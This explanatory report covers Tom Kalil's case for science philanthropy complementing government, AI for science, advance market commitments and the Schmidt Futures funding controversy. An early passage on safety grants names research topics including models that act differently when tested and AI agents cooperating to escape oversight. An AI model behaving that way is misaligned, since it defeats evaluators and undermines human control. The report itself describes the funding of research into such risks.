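In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences began a separate program for AI safety, with $10 million for 27 projects, or about $370,000 each on average. The work was to focus mainly on methods for testing large language models, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The grantees included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about its dangers, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing inflated claims about it. Researchers also got computing support from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models.

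The 2026 round offered larger grants. Applicants could request up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more, over one to three years, according to Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026). The research priorities also went well beyond testing. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) covers why models that behave well in training go wrong when conditions change, and how evaluators can learn anything from a model that acts differently when tested. It also covers how people can supervise systems that outperform them, and when several AI agents might cooperate to escape oversight.

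Schmidt Sciences also joined the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The British government's AI Security Institute set it up in July 2025 with more than £15 million from backers that also included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By the time the institute announced the first 60 grants, the fund had grown to £27 million.

Kalil had left Schmidt Futures before any of these safety grants, so they tell us about the Schmidts' priorities and not about his.

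### What Kalil has said about the risks of AI

Kalil has said very little about risks from AI itself. The dangers he discussed in August 2022 were those of the common task method. In his long interviews with Clearer Thinking and Hear This Idea, he talked about AI only as something useful. Matt Clancy, the economist who co-hosted the Hear This Idea interview, asked him a broad question about how government, business and philanthropy should divide up the work on AI, and Kalil answered by talking about AI for science.

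He came closest to discussing AI safety when he listed engineered pathogens among the threats that faster science could help counter. He didn't discuss whether the same tools might help someone make one. There is no good basis for crediting him with a position on AI safety. A few interviews don't show that he thinks the risks are small, since he usually spoke as an advocate for a particular policy.

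### AI for science at Renaissance Philanthropy

At Renaissance, Kalil kept making much the same argument to a wider group of donors. He told Hear This Idea that if he led a science agency, he would ask researchers which other datasets could have as much impact as the Protein Data Bank. He also wanted more money for self-driving laboratories, in which AI chooses the next experiment and machines carry it out, and for inverse design, which starts from the desired properties of a material or molecule and works backward.

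Renaissance now helps other donors fund such projects. In December 2024 it launched the AI for Math Fund with XTX Markets, Alex Gerko's trading firm. The fund initially had $9.2 million for resources such as datasets and software that many mathematicians can share. Renaissance is also involved in a $30 million challenge from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, for projects that use AI in science.

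### How his expectations have held up

Kalil was right that AlphaFold would not be a one-off within biology. Researchers have since used the Protein Data Bank to train RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins instead of predicting the shapes of existing ones. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, whose laboratory developed RFdiffusion.

Mathematics has moved even faster, although Kalil did not mention it among his priorities in 2022. AI systems now prove conjectures that had been open for decades. Mathematics suits the common task method unusually well because a program such as Lean can check a proposed proof at very little cost, so developers can train and test a model on as many new problems as they like. New data are almost free, compared with $50 a reaction in the chemistry example.

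But most of the recent progress in mathematics has come from general-purpose models trained on enormous amounts of text and code, rather than specialist systems like AlphaFold that learned from one field's dataset. Kalil, speaking three months before ChatGPT came out, didn't anticipate this. That progress weakens his case for building a large dataset in every field, at least where a computer can check the answers.

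His case is stronger in the laboratory sciences. A general model can suggest a promising molecule, but somebody still has to make it and test it. Drug researchers were still short of data in 2026, when Chris Maddison won an AI2050 fellowship to work on that problem, according to the University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*.

The goals Kalil cared about most also depend on more than prediction. He said in 2022 that it can take 17 to 20 years to discover and manufacture a new material, which is too slow for climate targets set for 2050. A better model mainly shortens discovery. Kalil compared AI to electricity, which greatly raised factory output only after owners rearranged their production lines around small electric motors. He expected science to need a similar reorganization, with automated laboratories and new ways of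 funding teams, to benefit fully from AI.

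## Why did Kalil think philanthropy should complement government, and what are the objections?

Kalil thought donors should pay for promising things that government won't try, and that government should take over the ones that work. He made the case in pieces, over several interviews, and it comes down to four claims:

1. Government can act on a much larger scale than any donor, but it takes longer.
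2. Agencies avoid risky projects because the party out of power will attack the administration for any failures.
3. Donors are free to back unproven ideas. They can also work on other countries' problems, which American taxpayers are reluctant to fund.
4. Once a donor has shown that something works, government can adopt it.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Critics worry most about the last one, because it lets a donor's choices steer public money.

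### Speed and risk

The best evidence on speed comes from Fast Grants, a pandemic fund that Schmidt Futures helped pay for, according to Marginal Revolution's *In Praise of Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison* (2021). The fund's founders wrote in a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021) that they made their first grants within 48 hours, while the National Institutes of Health typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. They estimated that some important work happened about six months sooner as a result, though the fund did not speed up vaccines.

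Kalil correctly recalled the fund's survey of its grantees, including the finding that 78 percent would change their research "a lot" if they were free to. But only 44 percent said they would pursue more hypotheses that other people consider unlikely, while 62 percent wanted to work outside their usual field. Many of these scientists therefore wanted freedom for something other than pursuing unlikely hypotheses.

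The founders also noticed that few organizations funded Fast Grants. Individuals were much more willing to back something that looked a bit weird, and some gave millions without ever speaking to the founders. Kalil's claim about bold donors may therefore apply more to rich people making their own decisions than to established foundations.

He offered less evidence that party politics makes government timid. He told Clearer Thinking that venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail, and that an administration can't tolerate so many failures because its opponents will use them against it. This is plausible, but DARPA, which he admired, has taken big risks under presidents of both parties. Kalil attributed this partly to hiring. DARPA's program managers stay for about four years and have their leaving date printed on their badges, so they are impatient and have little reason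 to play safe. If that is right, government could fix some of its caution without donors.

Matt Clancy, who interviewed Kalil on Hear This Idea, suggested another reason for caution. When he worked at the Department of Agriculture, he felt he had to be careful with money that people had not necessarily given willingly. This is a respectable reason for an agency to take fewer risks, though it doesn't apply to donors.

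### $66 billion and $4 million

Kalil's favorite example of a gap in public research was the Department of Labor. He told ideas42, a nonprofit that applies behavioral science to social problems, that the Department of Defense had a research budget of $66 billion, while Labor had $4 million. Defense had used AI to cut the time Navy recruits needed to learn a technical skill from years to months. Labor, which is responsible for helping civilians learn new skills, could not have conceived of or paid for such a program.

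The Labor figure is right for 2019, according to NCSES's *Federal obligations for research and development, by agency*. The Defense Department committed $58.8 billion to R&D that year and $66.7 billion the next. Kalil may have taken his number from the 2019 budget proposal, which had $66.0 billion in R&D for national defense as a whole, including nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy (NCSES's *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2019)).

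A bigger problem is that most of the Defense money pays for development, such as building and testing prototypes. Defense spent only $8.3 billion on research in 2019, according to NCSES's *Federal obligations for research, by agency*. That is about 2,000 times Labor's budget, compared with more than 16,000 times by Kalil's numbers. The gap is still enormous and supports his point.

Kalil first tried to close this kind of gap from inside government. He and Jim Shelton, Obama's deputy secretary of education, proposed a DARPA for education. Obama put it in his budget, but Congress would not agree. At Schmidt Futures, Kalil argued that donors could meanwhile demonstrate "what might be possible". In Spotlight on Poverty's *Leveraging Science and Technology to Confront Social Challenges*, his example of a goal was a training program of no more than six months that raises a low-wage worker's income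 by at least $10,000. He also wanted donors to pay for advocacy campaigns to expand the research capacity of agencies that deal with poverty.

Government has not followed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating an Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA-L) for the Department of Labor* proposed $100 million a year for five years, but the department's entire research budget had fallen to $2 million by 2024.

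The figures also support Kalil on problems abroad. He told Hear This Idea that the United States does little research on, for example, crops that can withstand climate change in sub-Saharan Africa, and that he saw no sign that taxpayers wanted more. In 2024 the US Agency for International Development committed $252 million to research and development, about an eighth of 1 percent of the federal total. The preliminary figure for 2025 is zero. Other agencies pay for some research that helps poor countries, but a donor can still make a large difference in this field.

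### How much donors give to research

*Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership* (Conn, Cowhey and colleagues, 2023) estimated that philanthropy provided $21.5 billion for research at American universities and nonprofits in 2021. The federal government gave the same institutions about $51 billion, so philanthropy provided roughly 42 cents for every federal dollar.

Philanthropy's share of all the money is smaller than 42 percent, because universities, companies and states also pay for a lot of the research. The same four researchers updated their estimate in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science Philanthropy’s Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, which put philanthropy at $22.4 billion in 2022, just over 20 percent of all research funding at these institutions.

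Around $5.7 billion of the $22.4 billion is income from university endowments, which come from gifts that donors made years or generations ago. The researchers estimated this part by assuming that it makes up a quarter of what universities spend on research from their own funds. Without it, philanthropy gave about 31 cents per federal dollar. The researchers admit to "some educated financial guesswork", but donors matter with or without the endowment income.

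It is harder to tell how much of the money goes to the risky, neglected work that Kalil had in mind. Conn and colleagues conclude that philanthropy makes American research more creative and more tolerant of risk. They base this on other scholars' work, their own experience and more than 30 interviews, many with leaders of universities and foundations. Those leaders know the system well, but many of them raise or give away this money for a living.

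### Paying only for success

Kalil was especially keen on the advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. The economist Michael Kremer helped develop the idea for vaccines against diseases of the poor, which drug companies neglect because the patients have no money. Five countries and the Gates Foundation promised to help pay for a vaccine against diseases such as pneumonia and meningitis, at a set price per dose, if companies could make a safe and effective one. This moved the risk of low demand from the companies to the buyers, but left the companies with the risk that the vaccine wouldn't work.

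Frontier applies the same method to removing carbon dioxide from the air. Stripe, Alphabet, Meta, Shopify and McKinsey committed $925 million to buy permanent carbon removal. Kalil told Clearer Thinking that the Stanford economist Susan Athey and Schmidt Futures helped design Frontier, but he did not explain who did what.

Suppose a startup needs $20 million to build its first plant, and Frontier agrees to buy 100,000 tons of carbon removal at $500 a ton. The startup can show investors a $50 million order. If the plant fails, the investors lose their $20 million and Frontier pays nothing. If a foundation had given the startup a $20 million grant instead, the foundation would have lost the money.

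Kalil said that before Frontier, carbon removal startups spent most of an investor meeting trying to explain who their customers would be. He said the $925 million pledge had transformed their ability to raise money, though he gave no figures and had an interest in the project. At $500 a ton, the pledge would buy 1.85 million tons of removal, a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of tons the world emits each year. Frontier is therefore worth the money mainly if the first plants make later ones much cheaper. Even then, somebody would have to keep buying removal, and government is the obvious candidate.

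Government could make more of these promises itself. It already guarantees trillions of dollars of loans, which commits it to pay when a borrower fails. Kalil found it perverse that government rarely commits to pay for success. One obstacle is that Congress often gives agencies two years to spend their money, but nobody knows when, or whether, an inventor will succeed. Government also has few people who can design such a promise. If the target is too hard or the reward too small, nobody tries, and if the wording is careless, someone will meet the target with a useless product. Donors can wait longer and hire the experts, so this is one of the better examples of philanthropy doing what government finds difficult. But government can manage it in an emergency, as when it promised to buy 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine.

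### Does government take over what donors start?

Philanthropy sometimes starts work that government later supports. The Kavli, Allen and Gatsby foundations held a meeting of nanoscientists and neuroscientists in 2011 that led to the BRAIN Initiative, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave the first $8 million for a digital survey of the sky, which government and private donors have funded for more than 25 years. The National Science Foundation's X-Labs program grew out of a model that donors had tested first.

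Supporters of science philanthropy naturally choose examples like these. To know how often the handover works, someone would also have to count the successful pilots that no agency adopted. Research at the Department of Labor suggests that a good argument and some private money are often not enough.

### Private money in the White House

Donors also helped pay people who worked in government, which drew the most serious criticism of Schmidt Futures. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1971, a federal agency can borrow an expert from a university or nonprofit for a limited time while the outside employer keeps paying the salary. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) placed fellows in the Biden administration this way, with funding from about 20 donors, including Schmidt Futures. Schmidt Futures reportedly could not use the act to pay officials directly because it was an LLC.

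Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, wrote to the director of OSTP about this on 10 January 2023 (Senator Grassley's office, 2023). Citing press reports, he wrote that Eric Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials through FAS. Grassley saw a possible conflict of interest because Schmidt also had investments in Google, other technology companies and a defense contractor that works on AI. He cited a reported White House email from August 2021 about a former Biden adviser who was due to join OSTP as an FAS fellow. According to the email, the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him. He reportedly became OSTP's acting chief of staff six weeks into the fellowship.

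Grassley asked for a list of everyone working at OSTP under the act, the agreements covering their conflicts of interest, and OSTP's communications with FAS and Schmidt Futures. He wanted them by 24 January.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil rights, had a broader complaint about Schmidt's role in AI policy. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, pointed out that Schmidt had also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission urged Congress to spend much more on AI, and Schmidt was investing in AI companies that stood to benefit. It refused to open its meetings and records to the public until EPIC sued and a court ordered it to. Winters wanted government to pay for its own expertise in overseeing AI so it would not have to rely on outsiders with conflicts of interest.

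Schmidt Futures had already answered the press reports in its *Statement on Science Funding* of 28 March 2022. It called OSTP "chronically underfunded" and said that government had used pooled philanthropic money to pay for staff for more than 25 years. It also said that FAS administered the fellowship fund and that Schmidt Futures had no control over which people, policies or agencies the money supported. It added that its own staff had made no policy decisions at OSTP, which kept full discretion over hiring.

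This is a fair answer to the charge that Schmidt Futures ran OSTP. Neither Grassley nor Winters identified a decision that a fellow had changed to help one of Schmidt's companies. But the answer doesn't address conflicts of interest. An official may treat a donor leniently without being told to, and outsiders couldn't tell. If the email is genuine, it also weakens the claim that the fund was neutral, because officials had linked Schmidt Futures' money to a particular person.

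Grassley, Winters and Schmidt Futures did not mention Kalil in any of these documents. He publicly recommended "tours of duty", in which experts join government for a few years and then leave, and he told Hear This Idea that people underrate hiring as a way to change science policy. His argument supports bringing in outsiders, but it would apply equally if taxpayers paid them.

The dispute still matters for Kalil's larger case because he wanted donors to test ideas and then persuade government to adopt them, which means that a rich person's interests can shape what the public later pays for. Officials are free to reject an idea when a donor funds an open experiment and publishes the results, but that independence is harder to keep when the donor also helps to pay them.

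### Is philanthropy only second best?

Clancy asked Kalil whether philanthropy is just a poor substitute for a government that does its job. Kalil replied that government leaves so many gaps that donors are unlikely to run out of things to do. If government improved enough for that to happen, he said, it would be "a high-class problem". He compared it to the worry in the late 1990s that the United States would pay off its debt and leave financial markets without Treasury bills. He also expected Americans to stay reluctant to pay for research that mainly helps other countries, however well their government worked.

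That is a good practical answer, and it is strongest for problems abroad. It won't satisfy someone who thinks voters rather than billionaires should set research priorities at home. Private money may also reduce the pressure on government to spend its own. By Schmidt Futures' own account, donors had helped to staff OSTP for 25 years and the office was still short of money. Congress might have neglected it anyway, but this doesn't fit the idea that donors fill a gap until government takes over.

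### Why the very rich give so little

Clancy told Kalil that roughly 2,000 American families have more than half a billion dollars each, and that they give away only a little over 1 percent of their wealth a year. Together they must own at least $1 trillion, so giving another 1 percent would add at least $10 billion a year. That is almost half of what philanthropy now provides for research at universities and nonprofits.

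Kalil thought the main reason was that many of these people are still busy running a company and raising a family, and they expect to deal with philanthropy when they retire. Bill Gates gave up his job at Microsoft, learned about malaria and built an organization of 2,000 people, and few want to do the same. Some still think of themselves as financiers rather than as people who give money away. Others see the press and public attack active donors and decide they don't need the trouble.

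These are impressions from meeting donors, and Kalil stressed how much donors differ from one another. He left out the simplest explanation, that some rich people would rather keep their money. Kalil didn't mind if it took longer to learn why the universe's expansion is speeding up, but delay does harm when the problem is a pandemic or climate change.

### Renaissance Philanthropy

Kalil designed Renaissance Philanthropy for donors who want to do more without building their own foundation. He named it after the period when rich Italian families supported Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci. In some cases a staff member starts with a view about what a field is missing, asks researchers for their best ideas and then looks for several donors to fund them together. In other cases a donor already has a cause, and Renaissance advises the donor or designs and runs a program.

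One of the first kind came from Joshua Elliott, the chief scientist. He thought funders were paying for models of how the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse, but not for research on whether engineers could do anything about it. A government agency might well find such research too speculative or too controversial. The example also shows the limits of private initiative, because donors can pay for the research but have no right to decide alone whether anyone should try to alter Antarctica.

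Renaissance also looks for what Kalil calls field strategists, the few scientists who can explain to a donor what would move their whole field forward, such as a way to measure something that nobody can measure yet. Most scientists who meet a donor ask for money for their own laboratory. Kalil found that donors from the technology industry like a clear goal for the next ten years and a way to check whether the team has reached it. A project with several donors depends less on one person's interests than it would have at Schmidt Futures, although the donors still choose what to fund.

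Renaissance also works with governments. It is a partner of Britain's ARIA and plans to help scientists learn to run ARIA-style programs and to bring in private money alongside public funds.

### When government cuts back

Kalil's case depends on the government continuing to fund more research than philanthropy does. American agencies committed $99.6 billion to research in 2024 and about $95.2 billion in 2025, according to preliminary figures from NCSES. Total spending on research and development stayed at about $194 billion, but only because the National Institute of Standards and Technology committed $6.7 billion more than the year before.

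Donors would have to increase their support for research at universities and nonprofits by about a fifth to replace the missing $4.3 billion. They could perhaps afford it, but money that keeps existing laboratories open can't also pay for the untested projects that Kalil wanted. Conn and his colleagues warned in 2025 that philanthropy can't replace federal support and does the most good alongside it.

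Agencies may be losing people as well as money. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* suggests that Congress look into whether reported staff cuts will affect how agencies spend their 2026 research budgets. Kalil's plan depends on government staff to notice a successful pilot, argue for it and run it.
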